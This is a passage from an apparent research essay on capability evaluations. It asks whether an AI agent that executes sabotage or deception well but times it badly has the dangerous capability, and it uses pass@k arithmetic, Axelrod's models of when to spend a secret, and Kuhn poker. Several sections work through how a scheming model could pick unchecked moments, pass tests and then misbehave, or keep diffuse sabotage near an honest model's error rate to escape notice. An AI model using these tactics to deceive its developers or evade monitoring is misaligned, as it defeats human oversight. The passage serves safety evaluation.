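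The disagreement may therefore seem to be only about words. Everyone can accept that the agent is able to perform the steps but unable to keep up the deception for a year. Some people use "the capability" to mean the first ability and others use it to mean the second, so they have nothing left to dispute once they specify which one they mean.

They may still disagree about which X to use, and the choice matters in practice. Suppose a learner driver steers and brakes perfectly but relies on an instructor to say when to pull out. Whether the learner "can drive" sounds like a question about words. Parents deciding whether to lend the learner a car want to know what will happen when nobody is in the passenger seat. They can ask whether the learner drives safely without an instructor, and they don't have to settle what "can drive" means.

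A developer is in the same position if it wants to predict whether a model acting alone will deceive the company. A test in which someone else picks the moment measures the wrong thing. Harding and Sharadin make a related point about *ecological validity*, which is how closely a test resembles the conditions in which people will use the model. A model that will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies needs a test with plenty of those reviews. They set aside what people can do with a model's help, which is a separate question when a user chooses the moment.

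Basing the wording of X on the harm has a drawback, because a company can make almost any model fail by adding demands to X. Few agents could deceive an organisation for a year, but many harms need much less time. If an unsafe model is due for release on Friday, a false result that goes undetected until then may be enough. An agent that fails the year-long test could still produce such a result, so a developer that reported only the failure would falsely reassure people. The wording has to include everything the harm requires and nothing more.

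Defining X too broadly could also make every obstacle to the harm count as a missing capability. Two limits prevent this. The condition "if it tried" excludes unwillingness, so a model that could deceive the company but never would still has the capability. The comparison with a better agent excludes obstacles that no agent could overcome. Poor timing falls under neither exclusion, so it can count as an inability when the harm depends on the agent choosing its own moment.

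### How reliable is reliable enough

An agent with poor timing will sometimes act at a good moment by accident. If it does, it has deceived the organisation, and it seems strange to say that it couldn't.

In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), Anthony Kenny considers a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Kenny denies that the player has the ability to hit it, because the player can't do it again. Harding and Sharadin make the same point with an imaginary program that produces text at random. The program has some chance of producing any output a real model might give, but hardly anyone would say that it can write a legal brief. They allow a sense of "can" in which whoever does something could do it, but this sense is of little use to evaluators because it would mean that the random program can do nearly everything.

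Frequent success isn't always enough for an ability either. Kenny also observes that someone who can't see the faces of an ordinary pack of cards can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but can't pick a red one on request. They will draw a red card about half the time, and would nearly always draw one if nine-tenths of the pack were red, but they wouldn't control the colour in either case.

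The same could happen with sabotage. If nobody checks the experiments on 95 afternoons out of 100, an agent that alters the data once, on a random afternoon, will get away with it 95% of the time, even though it can't tell a good moment from a bad one. Mele distinguishes a *simple ability* to do something from an ability to do it *intentionally*. A person rolling a fair die can roll a six in the simple sense, but not intentionally. Similarly, the agent can alter the data intentionally, but it has only a simple ability to pick an unchecked afternoon, even though it will usually pick one.

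Whether the random saboteur can deceive the organisation depends on which situations the evaluator has in mind. Jaster thinks that having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. That proportion is high in this careless organisation and would be low in a careful one. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer call a disposition *strong* if it very probably shows itself in the right conditions, and *robust* if it does so across a wide range of conditions. A dog that always sits for its owner and never for anyone else has a strong disposition that isn't robust. Similarly, the random saboteur succeeds dependably only while the organisation stays careless.

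A developer could make the random saboteur fail by checking more often, whereas an agent with good timing might adapt. Until then, the random saboteur is dangerous. An evaluator who concluded that it lacks the capability because its successes were partly luck would underestimate the risk, despite being right about its timing.

How often an agent must succeed to count as able also depends on the harm. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful outputs, such as hate speech, people may worry if the model produces them in even one situation. A success rate of one in twenty would be a poor reason to say that someone can play darts, but it could be enough to worry a company if the one success meant releasing an unsafe model.

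Kenny's hopeless darts player lacks the ability to hit the bullseye but could still hit it by luck, so standing in front of it would be unsafe. Similarly, a model that cannot reliably choose its moment may still have an unacceptable chance of choosing a good one. An inability argument based on poor timing must therefore include an estimate of how often the model would succeed by luck.

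## How much timing matters when a failed attempt is the last

An agent with poor timing succeeds by luck more often when good moments are common and when it can try again after a failure. Both effects can be large, as a simplified example shows.

An agent wants to falsify a safety result without anyone noticing. One occasion in ten is good, because nobody is likely to check the result, and the agent succeeds on 90% of these. The rest are poor, and it succeeds on 10% of them. Good occasions come at random, and the agent can wait as long as it likes. It falsifies the result equally well every time, so its chance of success depends only on which occasion it chooses.

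### One attempt

An agent that picks its occasion at random has a 10% chance of a good one, where its chance of success is 90%, and a 90% chance of a poor one, where its chance of success is 10%. Its overall chance of success is (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1), or 18%.

Suppose the agent now considers each occasion in turn and acts on the first one it judges good. It recognises 90% of good occasions (a hit rate, H, of 0.9) but mistakes 20% of poor ones for good (a false-alarm rate, F, of 0.2). Out of 100 occasions, it will approve 9 of the 10 good ones and 18 of the 90 poor ones. Only a third of the occasions it approves are good, so it succeeds about 37% of the time. That is twice as often as an agent that picks at random, but the attempt is still more likely to fail than succeed.

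If F falls to 0.02, the agent approves fewer than two poor occasions in every 100, and its chance of success rises to about 77%. An agent with perfect judgement succeeds 90% of the time.

| How the agent chooses | Share of attempts on good occasions | Chance of success | Average number of occasions until it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 18% | 1 |
| H = 0.9, F = 0.2 | 33% | 37% | 3.7 |
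| H = 0.9, F = 0.02 | 83% | 77% | 9.3 |
| Perfect judgement | 100% | 90% | 10 |

Better timing can make this agent five times as likely to succeed. Better execution helps much less if it improves the agent's chances only on good occasions. Even if the agent never failed on those occasions, its chance of success at a random moment would rise only from 18% to 19%. Better execution can make up for bad timing if it also helps on poor occasions. For example, an agent whose false data survived half of all checks would succeed 54% of the time at random moments.

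In a careless organisation where nine occasions in ten were good, an agent choosing at random would succeed 82% of the time, and perfect judgement would add only eight percentage points.

An agent may be able to improve its results just by becoming more cautious, without better judgement. If its impressions of good and poor occasions follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, the agent with an F of 0.2 could lower it to 0.02 this way. It would then recognise only about 53% of good occasions, but its chance of success would rise to about 70%, because missing a good occasion does no harm when the agent can wait for another. It would wait for about 14 occasions on average instead of about four. A developer that measured a success rate of 37% could therefore be badly wrong to treat it as the limit of the agent's timing, since an instruction to act only when very confident might nearly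 double the rate.

### Repeated attempts

If failures have no consequences, an agent can make up for bad timing by trying often. A random attempt fails 82% of the time, so ten independent attempts all fail about 14% of the time (0.82^10). The agent therefore has about an 86% chance of at least one success, compared with 77% for a much more perceptive agent with only one attempt.

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries *pass@k*. If each try succeeds with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

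pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k to measure a model's "capability" on mathematics questions, and "accuracy" to mean how often it succeeds on a single try. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly holds that a model lacks a capability if it can't find a solution however many times it tries. It counts a problem as reliably solvable if a single try succeeds at least 12.5% of the time, because eight tries will then produce at least one solution on average. An agent that acts at randomly chosen moments succeeds 18% of the time, so by that standard it can reliably falsify the safety result.

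This is a sensible standard for a *repeatable* harm, meaning one that an attacker can easily attempt again after failing. A criminal who wants a model to find a flaw in a program, and can test its answers on a private copy, can ignore 99 failures and use the one success. A *single-chance hazard* is a harm where someone is likely to notice one failed attempt and prevent any more. If the falsified safety result is such a hazard, the agent's 86% chance over ten tries is irrelevant, because the agent will probably never get a second try.

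Many harms fall between the two. If each failure ends the agent's access with probability d, and the agent otherwise keeps trying, its chance of eventually succeeding is p / (p + (1 − p)d). Good timing matters less as d falls. When half of all failures end its access, the random agent eventually succeeds 31% of the time and the agent with an F of 0.02 succeeds 87% of the time. When a tenth of failures do, the figures are 69% and 97%.

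Pass@k leaves out selection because it counts any success, however many failures came with it, and someone else has to pick out the success. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) treats producing a correct answer and picking it as separate problems for systems that generate many answers and submit one. In one set of results, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an old and fairly weak model, eventually produced a correct answer to 98% of the mathematics problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which released the answers that Iyengar analysed, also found that common methods of picking an answer stopped improving long before the models stopped finding new correct answers.

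Choosing when to act is harder in one respect than choosing an answer. An agent can compare all its possible answers before submitting one, but it has to take or pass up each opportunity to act before it sees the next.

A developer that tracks only pass@k can also miss an improvement that matters. Kim and colleagues trained a small model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 62.6% to 74.8%, but its pass@k over many tries did not improve. The model had become more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer, and developers should worry about first-try reliability when a hazard allows only one attempt.

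Pass@k can also overstate the danger of repeated attempts if the evaluator calculates it from an average success rate. The 86% figure assumes that each try has its own chance of falling on a good occasion. If the organisation is careless or vigilant for months at a time, all ten tries may meet the same conditions, and the chance of at least one success falls to 69%. Iyengar reports the same effect in mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average problem 27% of the time, which would give it a 96% chance of success in ten tries if every problem were equally hard. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems.

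### When failure has a cost

An agent that loses something by failing might do better not to try. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this in programming, where a system can keep generating code until some of it passes a set of tests. The tests miss some bugs, and more attempts don't make the tests any better at catching them. When faulty code did more harm than working code did good, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

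The same arithmetic applies to a saboteur. If it loses as much from a failure as it gains from a success, acting at random has an expected value of 0.18 − 0.82, or −0.64. With a 77% chance of success, the expected value is about +0.53. Poor timing could therefore deter a saboteur as well as make it fail, but only if the saboteur knows its timing is poor.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) works out what an AI system should do if it wants to misbehave but can't tell tests from real use. The system must misbehave with the same probability on every input. Its developer runs 1,000 tests and won't deploy it if it misbehaves in any of them. If the system gains nothing from behaving well in real use, its best choice is to misbehave with probability 1 in 1,001, which gives it about a 37% chance of passing the tests. If behaving well is worth even a thousandth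 as much to it as misbehaving, its best choice is never to misbehave.

The system in this calculation cannot choose when to misbehave, so it behaves well almost all the time. Over a million uses it would still misbehave about a thousand times, assuming that nobody withdraws it once it is in use. The system has only one chance to misbehave during testing but can do so repeatedly afterwards, so its poor timing protects people only until the tests end.

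### When to spend a secret

Political scientists studied situations that allow only one attempt long before AI developers did. During the Second World War, British intelligence turned German spies into double agents and used them to send false reports to Germany. Each important lie risked exposing the agent who told it, so using an agent for a minor deception could mean losing that agent before the invasion of France. Waiting was also risky, because the Germans might discover the agent anyway.

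Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, argues that anyone with a cracked code, a spy or a new weapon faces this choice of when to risk it and when to save it for something more important. Occasions in his analysis differ in their *stakes*, meaning how much a success would be worth, whereas those in the sabotage example differ in how likely the agent is to succeed.

Axelrod illustrates the choice with a dice game. His figures match a game in which each roll costs $3.50, and the player can stop at any time and collect $3 for every spot on the last roll. The best strategy is to stop at the first roll of three or more. That roll is 4.5 on average, which pays $13.50, and it takes an average of 1.5 rolls to get, which cost $5.25, so the player makes $8.25 on average. Taking the first roll whatever it is makes $7 on average. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the rolls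 cost $21 and the six pays $18.

An opponent may therefore behave honestly over small matters in order to deceive over a large one. Axelrod suggests that leaders may be overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. A long record of honest behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks if nothing important depended on any of it. Axelrod also notes that negotiators can sometimes reduce the danger by dividing a treaty into stages with roughly equal stakes, so that neither side ever stands to gain from breaking the agreement by surprise.

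### Stealth and persistence

In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended this reasoning to secret means of getting into a rival's computer systems, which they call *resources*. They assume that the attacker knows the current stakes, and how often different stakes occur, but not what the stakes will be next year. Their mathematical model uses five quantities:

- *Stealth*, S, is the probability that the resource will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
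- *Persistence*, P, is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it now.
- The *discount*, w, is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. They set it at 0.9.
- The *threshold*, T, is the lowest stakes at which the attacker will use the resource.
- The *gain*, G(T), is the average stakes on the occasions when the attacker does use it.

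The attacker has to choose the threshold T. If T is low, the attacker uses the resource often but gains less each time. Raising it saves the resource for more important occasions, which may come too late.

Let q be the probability that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and V the value of owning the resource. If the stakes reach the threshold, the attacker gains G(T) and keeps the resource with probability S. If they don't, the attacker gains nothing and keeps it with probability P. So:

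V = q(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

V appears on both sides because a resource that survives the year is worth as much as it was at the start. Solving for V gives:

V = qG(T) / (1 − wP + qw(P − S))

In one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4.

| Threshold, T | Chance of use each year, q | Average gain, G(T) | Value, V |
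|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 6.0 | 2.94 |

The best threshold is 3. For that row, the numerator is 0.67 × 4.5, or 3, and the denominator is 0.28 + 0.24, or 0.52, so the ratio is 5.77.

A single decision shows more clearly why to stop at 3. Using the resource lowers its chance of surviving the year from P to S, so the attacker loses w(P − S)V in future value. Here that loss is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1. The attacker should use the resource whenever the stakes are higher than this, so it should act at 3 but not at 2, which falls just short.

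Stealth and persistence both make a resource more valuable, but they have opposite effects on timing, again because using a resource can reduce its chance of surviving. As stealth rises towards persistence, that reduction becomes small, so the attacker has little reason to save the resource. With persistence at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1. High persistence favours waiting, because an unused resource will probably still be there when the stakes are higher. If persistence is only 0.1, the resource will probably be useless next year anyway, so the attacker should use it at once.

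Rare but very large stakes also favour waiting. If the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, the best threshold is 8 for the same persistence and stealth. If the stakes never change, waiting has no benefit. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals with stolen credit card details, who should start using the details as soon as possible and continue until they stop working.

Axelrod and Iliev assume that the attacker reads the current stakes perfectly, so their threshold describes readiness to act, not the ability to tell high stakes from low ones. But their formula can also be used to calculate what that ability is worth. An attacker without it would gain nothing by waiting, and would do best to use the resource every year. In the example in the table, that attacker would get 5.47 instead of 5.77, so reading the stakes perfectly adds only about 5%. The difference is much larger for a resource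 that lasts indefinitely if unused but never survives use (P = 1, S = 0), with stakes that run from 1 to 32. The attacker who can't read the stakes gets 10.5, while the one who can waits for 32 and gets 21.3. Timing matters most when using the resource is certain to destroy it and the stakes are far higher on a few occasions than on the rest.

Persistence matters in the sabotage example as well. The agent with perfect judgement succeeds 90% of the time only because it can wait forever. If it had a 5% chance of losing its access after each occasion, perhaps because the company replaced it with a newer model, its chance of success would fall to 62%. If its chance of keeping access after each occasion were only about 56%, waiting for a good occasion would succeed 18% of the time, the same as acting immediately.

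Defenders can change both stealth and persistence. Better detection lowers stealth, which makes a patient attacker wait for higher stakes. Attacks become rarer, but a quiet period is also less reassuring. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate. Finding and fixing flaws faster lowers persistence, so attackers use their resources sooner and on less important occasions.

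### How well the historical cases fit

Axelrod and Iliev compare their model with four cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. They judge that its persistence was low, because it relied on several undiscovered flaws at once, and that its stealth was high, because it went unnoticed for 17 months. The stakes were also high, since delaying Iran's nuclear programme would be worth much less once Iran could build a weapon. All three favour using the worm early, as the attackers did.

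An Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company quickly noticed and stopped it, and cleaned up within four days. Such low stealth would normally favour waiting. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the early use to high stakes, because Iran presumably wanted to show quickly that it would respond to Stuxnet. The Chinese army's routine industrial espionage is also hard to explain at first, because its stealth was only moderate and the stakes were not especially high. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected its resources to become useless soon, or some careless targets not to notice.

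These explanations are plausible, but they are a weak test of the model. Nobody measured the stakes or the persistence before the attacks, and Axelrod and Iliev infer them partly from when the attacks took place. Almost any early attack would fit the model if one can conclude afterwards that the attacker must have thought the stakes were high.

The remaining case is more informative because what the country did was not the best choice under the model. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, materials needed to make electronics and cars, abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. China's hold over the market had high persistence, since other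 countries had been content to buy the cheaper Chinese supply, and low stealth, since using it alerted everyone to the danger. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved it for something more important than the captain's release.

They also thought that China had lost the ability to apply this pressure again. They made that judgement in 2014, and China used limits on rare-earth exports as leverage again in 2025, during its trade dispute with the United States. If China kept more of this ability after 2010 than they believed, using it then was less of a mistake.

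### Choosing a time instead of a threshold

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that nobody can measure stakes or a threshold well enough to act on them. In a tense political situation, leaders regard every crisis as high-stakes. They also find it unrealistic to treat each year's stakes as unrelated to the previous year's, and they criticize the earlier model because it does not explicitly include losses, such as the damage to relations between the United States and Germany after the discovery that the United States had allegedly tapped the German chancellor's phone.

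Their alternative drops stakes and thresholds and asks directly when to launch an attack. It keeps P, S and w, and adds a gain G(t) and a loss L(t) for each moment t. The value of launching at time τ is:

V(τ) = P^τ w^τ G(τ) + the sum, over every later time t, of w^t (E[G(t)] S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] (1 − S^(t−τ)))

E means "expected value". The part before the sum is the gain at launch, which shrinks as the attacker waits. Each term in the sum covers a later time and combines the gain if the attack is still undetected with the loss if someone has discovered it.

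Paulson and Griffin prove that when gains and losses stay constant or shrink at a steady rate, an attacker should launch now if doing so has a positive total value, and otherwise never. Waiting can't help because no better occasion is coming, so the attacker needs to judge whether to act but not when.

They also consider gains that rise or fall unpredictably. In 10,000 simulations over ten time steps, when the gains changed by small amounts, the best moment to launch was typically the last step. When the changes were ten times as large, it usually came near the start. But they picked the best moment in each simulation after seeing how the gains had turned out, which no real attacker can do, so their results give little guidance on how to choose when to launch.

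The formula also wrongly applies persistence to the gain at launch but not to later gains, so a resource that had stopped working before the launch could still bring in gains afterwards. This may partly explain why persistence made little difference when they reconsidered the Chinese espionage case. The now-or-never rule for constant gains and losses doesn't depend on this error, because applying persistence to every term only makes waiting less attractive.

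Paulson and Griffin's own quantities are not obviously easier to measure. They suggest that decision-makers agree on estimates of gains and losses, but these are the same leaders who regard every crisis as high-stakes. For the attack on Saudi Aramco, they calculate how large a gain would justify launching immediately, then conclude that Iran must have expected at least that much or thought its future gains very uncertain. The same backward reasoning weakens the original case studies. On the rare-earth case, they agree with Axelrod and Iliev that China would probably have gained more by waiting.

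A developer would face the same difficulty in putting numbers on an inability argument. The 18% chance of success at a random moment assumes that one occasion in ten is good, and the developer would have trouble checking that share because it would probably have strengthened any checks it knew were weak. It can more easily find out whether a failed attempt would end the agent's access, for example by staging failures and seeing whether its staff notice. If they usually don't, the developer should expect the agent to get more than one try, and the agent's poor timing offers much less protection.

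## The argument that timing is constitutive, tested on three hazards

Poor timing can make a harm much less likely, but that doesn't show that an agent is unable to cause it. Arguing that the agent is unable to cause it requires the stronger claim that good timing is *constitutive* of the dangerous capability, meaning part of the capability itself. The case for that claim has five steps.

1. A dangerous capability is the ability to bring about a specified harm reliably.
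2. For some harms, an ill-timed attempt fails and ends further attempts.
3. So bringing about those harms reliably requires good selection.
4. Whatever reliable success requires of the agent itself is part of the ability.
5. So a model that executes well but selects badly lacks the dangerous capability.

### Reliability and second chances

"Reliably" is too strict for the worst harms, because no company would accept even the 18% success rate of the agent that picked its moments at random. Replacing "reliably" with "often enough to matter" fixes the first premise but makes the argument apply to fewer harms, because an agent can reach a low threshold by luck. If the company could tolerate only a 1% chance of a false result, the agent with random timing would still have the dangerous capability.

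The second premise, that a failed attempt ends further attempts, is plausible at a company watching for sabotage. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic expects that a handful of clear, detected attempts could lead it to withdraw the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. It also expects that catching even a small share of attempts to sabotage important research would lead staff to look for the others, and that they could reverse most of the damage if they found it quickly. A badly timed attempt could therefore undo a saboteur's earlier successes as well as prevent later ones.

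But these are predictions, and a handful is more than one. The premise is true of a company only if someone there would notice the failure. Anthropic had not tested its automatic monitors end to end, and had made only a modest effort to check how reliably staff report bad behaviour.

Even if one failure ends an agent's chances, the agent needs to choose its moment well only if good moments are fairly rare and its execution isn't strong enough to succeed at bad ones. An evaluator can check this by having the agent act at random times instead of times it chooses. If its success rate hardly changes, the harm doesn't require good timing, and the argument fails at the third step.

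### A part or a precondition

An AI agent also needs electricity to alter any figure, but nobody would call electricity part of the agent's ability to commit sabotage. Electricity is a *precondition*, something that has to be in place before the agent can use the ability. Anyone who thinks selection is part of the ability has to explain how it differs from electricity.

The fourth premise contains one answer, because it covers only what success requires "of the agent itself". Clarke's *Free Will and Abilities to Act* examines a similar distinction drawn by the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin. Having a *narrow* ability means having what it takes to do something, including the skill or know-how and the mental and physical capacity to use it. A *wide* ability adds the means and the opportunity, with nothing external in the way. A guitarist whose only guitar is in a locked cupboard has the narrow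 ability to play but not the wide one.

Vihvelin holds that two people who are exactly alike internally and live under the same laws of nature have the same narrow abilities. By this standard, electricity is part of a model's wide ability, because a power cut changes nothing inside the model. The model's judgement is part of its narrow ability, because it would stay the same if the model were moved to another company.

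Working out that an afternoon will be quiet is something the agent does, even though the quiet afternoon itself is part of the agent's surroundings. This answers the possible objection that timing is a matter of opportunity, which Vihvelin also assigns to the wide ability.

However, being internal to the agent isn't enough. On Vihvelin's account, a sleeping guitarist lacks even the narrow ability to play. Playing requires being awake, but that is hardly part of knowing how to play. Vihvelin accepts that a pianist still knows how to play while unconscious during surgery, and calls what the pianist keeps a general ability. An AI agent similarly has internal requirements, such as an undamaged memory, that are no more relevant to sabotage than to booking flights. The fourth premise is therefore too broad as it stands.

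A requirement is part of an ability if it is internal to the agent and also guides the agent towards success at that particular task. The second condition excludes electricity, wakefulness and a working memory, because they support whatever the agent does, including its mistakes. Good selection meets it, because it makes the agent act when an attempt would succeed and hold back when it would fail. A calendar of colleagues' holidays provides guidance but isn't internal, so it is a means. Thinking to consult the calendar and drawing the right conclusion from it meet both conditions.

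This answer works for electricity, but it depends on where we draw the line between the agent and its tools. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to call an outside program that calculates the best action in a poker game, which brought its play up to the state of the art. A developer assessing safety should therefore assess the model together with every tool it could obtain, because those tools may make up for the model's poor selection of actions.

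The philosopher Ernest Sosa's work suggests a different objection, that selection is an ability of its own. In his example, described in a review of his book *Epistemic Explanations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a hunter called Diana has one competence for hitting her target and a second-order competence for choosing her shots. A shot that succeeds through her aim is good, but one that succeeds through both competences is better. If Diana chose an almost impossible shot, she would show poor shot selection but be no worse at archery.

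That is right about archery, but hunting also involves choosing which shots to take, so a hunter needs both competences. In 3:16am's *The Virtue Epistemologist*, Sosa contrasts hunting with competition archery, where archers have so little choice of shots that assessing risk hardly affects how well they perform. He adds in *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016) that a competitor has to shoot when their turn comes. Someone with perfect aim who always shoots at deer that are out of range could win competitions and still be unable to feed a family by hunting.

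An agent that has to find its own moment for sabotage must choose its shot, as the hunter does, but a test that names the experiment and the time leaves it only to aim, like the competitor. Sosa's distinction between aim and shot selection is still useful to evaluators because the two can improve separately, so a developer should measure both.

### Bluffing in a three-card game

Bluffing in poker supports the fourth premise. Anyone can push a chip forward, so the skill lies in choosing which cards to bluff with and how often. In 1950, the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a version of poker small enough to solve completely. His paper *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* uses three cards numbered 1 to 3, which players now often replace with a jack, a queen and a king.

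Each of the two players puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player can bet another chip or *check* (pass without betting). If the first player checks, the second can bet or check. A player who faces a bet can *call*, by matching it, or *fold*, giving up the chips already in the middle. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A player who bets with a jack is bluffing, because a jack can win only if the opponent folds. A player with a king can set a trap by checking, which may tempt the opponent to bet.

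A pair of strategies is in *equilibrium* when neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (Ganzfried, 2021) sets out every equilibrium of Kuhn's game card by card. The first player can choose any value of α from 0 to 1.

| Situation | With a jack | With a queen | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, at the start | Bets with probability α/3 | Checks | Bets with probability α |
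| First player, after checking and then facing a bet | Folds | Calls with probability α/3 + 1/3 | Calls |
| Second player, after a check | Bets with probability 1/3 | Checks | Bets |
| Second player, facing a bet | Folds | Calls with probability 1/3 | Calls |

With these strategies, the second player wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. In every equilibrium, at least one player has to vary unpredictably how they play a given card.

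The second player bluffs with one jack in three because that rate makes calling and folding equally good for a first player with a queen. Suppose the first player has a queen, checks and then faces a bet. The second player is equally likely to hold a jack or a king and always bets with a king, so the first player faces three kings for every jack. Calling costs one chip and wins the three already in the middle. It therefore wins three chips once for every three times it loses one, and does no better or worse than folding. If the second player bluffed less often, the first player would do better to fold every queen, and if the second player bluffed more often, to call with every queen.

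Bluffing at the wrong rate can turn an average gain into a loss. The second player normally gains an average of 1/18 of a chip. If they never bluff but otherwise play the same way, they lose an average of 1/18 to an opponent who takes full advantage. If they bluff with every jack, they lose 1/6.

The choice of card matters too. The second player gains nothing by betting with a queen after a check, because an opponent with a jack will fold, and would have lost anyway, while an opponent with a king will call and win.

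The best bluffing rate depends on the size of the bet, so a player can't memorise a single rate. Kuhn shows that if the opening stake is a and the bet is b, the second player should usually bluff with probability b/(2a + b). That is one jack in five when the bet is half the stake, one in three when they are equal and three in seven when the bet is one and a half times the stake. A larger bet makes calling riskier, so the second player can bluff more often before the opponent starts to call every time. But once the bet reaches twice the stake, the second player should never bluff, because the first player then checks every king as a trap, and bluffing into those kings loses at least as much as the other bluffs could win.

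If choosing well were only a precondition for bluffing, the ability to bluff would consist of pushing a chip forward, and everyone would have it equally. The game therefore supports the fourth premise, at least for activities that are trivial to carry out. It doesn't support the premise that failure ends further attempts, because a player caught bluffing loses one extra chip and can play another hand.

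The game also shows that how much selection matters depends on the opponent. If the first player always keeps to the equilibrium strategy, the second player's bluffing rate doesn't affect the average result, because the gains and losses from bluffing with a jack cancel out. The rate matters only when the opponent might notice a pattern and respond. Similarly, a deceptive agent has less reason to ration its lies if its organisation never reviews its past work.

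### Playing badly with good information

Language models don't always choose well in this game, even when they can tell good cards from bad ones. *Skill Issue* (2026), which compares models' play across languages, finds that one of Google's Gemma models bet with a king at least 92.2% of the time and bluffed at most 2.4%. *Skill Issue* calls this conservative and not necessarily optimal. Although the model was too cautious about bluffing, it bet too often with a queen, between 41.6% of the time (in Malay) and 63.3% (in Hebrew). In equilibrium, neither player bets with a queen.

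Poor choices like these don't establish that a model lacks the information it needs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three language models in several games, including a larger version of Kuhn's game with three players and 20 cards. They trained simple decoders to estimate hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the models' internal activity. These estimates were usually more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked. Choosing the best actions based on the decoded estimates would have improved the models' results in about 95% of games.

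If a reminder could fix a model's poor selection, the model would have an ability it wasn't using. But in these games, reminding the model by adding the decoded estimates to the prompt didn't consistently improve play. Dai and colleagues describe a cruder failure, in which a small model correctly reasoned that it should fold a weak hand and then raised the bet. Both studies concentrate on small or old models, so they are a poor guide to how well the best current models bluff. They do show that a model can reason well and still choose badly, so an evaluator can't assume that good reasoning will lead to good choices or that bad choices reflect a lack of knowledge.

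### One lie and a hundred checks

A single lie may need very little selection, because a listener who rarely checks will probably believe it whenever the agent tells it.

A deception that has to last for months is much more demanding. If each check independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the deception survives 100 checks only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). The agent could raise this to about 90% by lying well enough to cut the chance of exposure to 0.1% per check. It could also reach about 90% without lying any better, by choosing matters that people rarely examine, so that its lies faced only ten checks instead of 100. Choosing well would then help as much as making each lie ten times less likely to be exposed by a check.

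Real checks aren't independent, because each lie limits what the agent can say later, and one exposed lie may lead people to re-examine the rest. Both effects make lying rarely more valuable. The agent also has to keep track of what its colleagues believe. Sobotka and colleagues found that their models' estimates became less consistent over repeated rounds of a game, and they warn that short tests can miss failures that appear late. A model that can deceive testers for an afternoon may therefore be unable to do so for months.

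Some long deceptions need hardly any sense of timing. Someone living under a false name has to give the same name at every check, which takes consistency but few choices about when to lie. Timing is constitutive of a long deception only if the agent has to keep deciding when to deceive and when to be honest.

### Decisive and diffuse sabotage

Sabotage is *decisive* when an agent does most of the damage in one or very few acts, and *diffuse* when it makes a large amount of work slightly worse. Anthropic assesses both as ways Opus 4.6 could undermine safety research. It expects decisive sabotage to require few but complex harmful actions, and diffuse sabotage to require many simple ones.

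Anthropic describes two challenges for decisive sabotage. The model would have to find a high-stakes opportunity where it is unlikely to be caught, and then do as much damage as possible. Anthropic includes both selection and execution when it judges how complex the sabotage would be. That fits the view that selection is part of what the model must be able to do, although a list of challenges doesn't prove it.

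Good opportunities to falsify an experiment are scarce, partly because careful researchers tend to check the most important results most. Anthropic, for example, tries not to rely too heavily on any one result, and investigates its findings in more ways as it comes to depend on them. An agent that chose at random would usually pick an experiment that hardly mattered or one that several people were examining. To succeed, it would have to find an exception, such as an important result that everyone assumes someone else has checked.

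Diffuse sabotage needs no such exception. It might involve writing faulty code, pursuing unpromising ideas or taking too long over experiments, and Anthropic thinks each act could be quite simple. No single moment matters, because any one failure looks like an ordinary mistake and does little damage.

The saboteur still has to control how often it does this. Suppose an honest model makes mistakes in about 50 of every 1,000 tasks, normally varying by about seven either way through chance. A saboteur that spoiled ten more would be hard to tell from an unlucky honest model, whichever ten it chose. If it spoiled an extra 50 instead, the total would double and someone would probably investigate. Anthropic likewise notes that the model would have to keep its failures close to what people would expect from its performance on other work.

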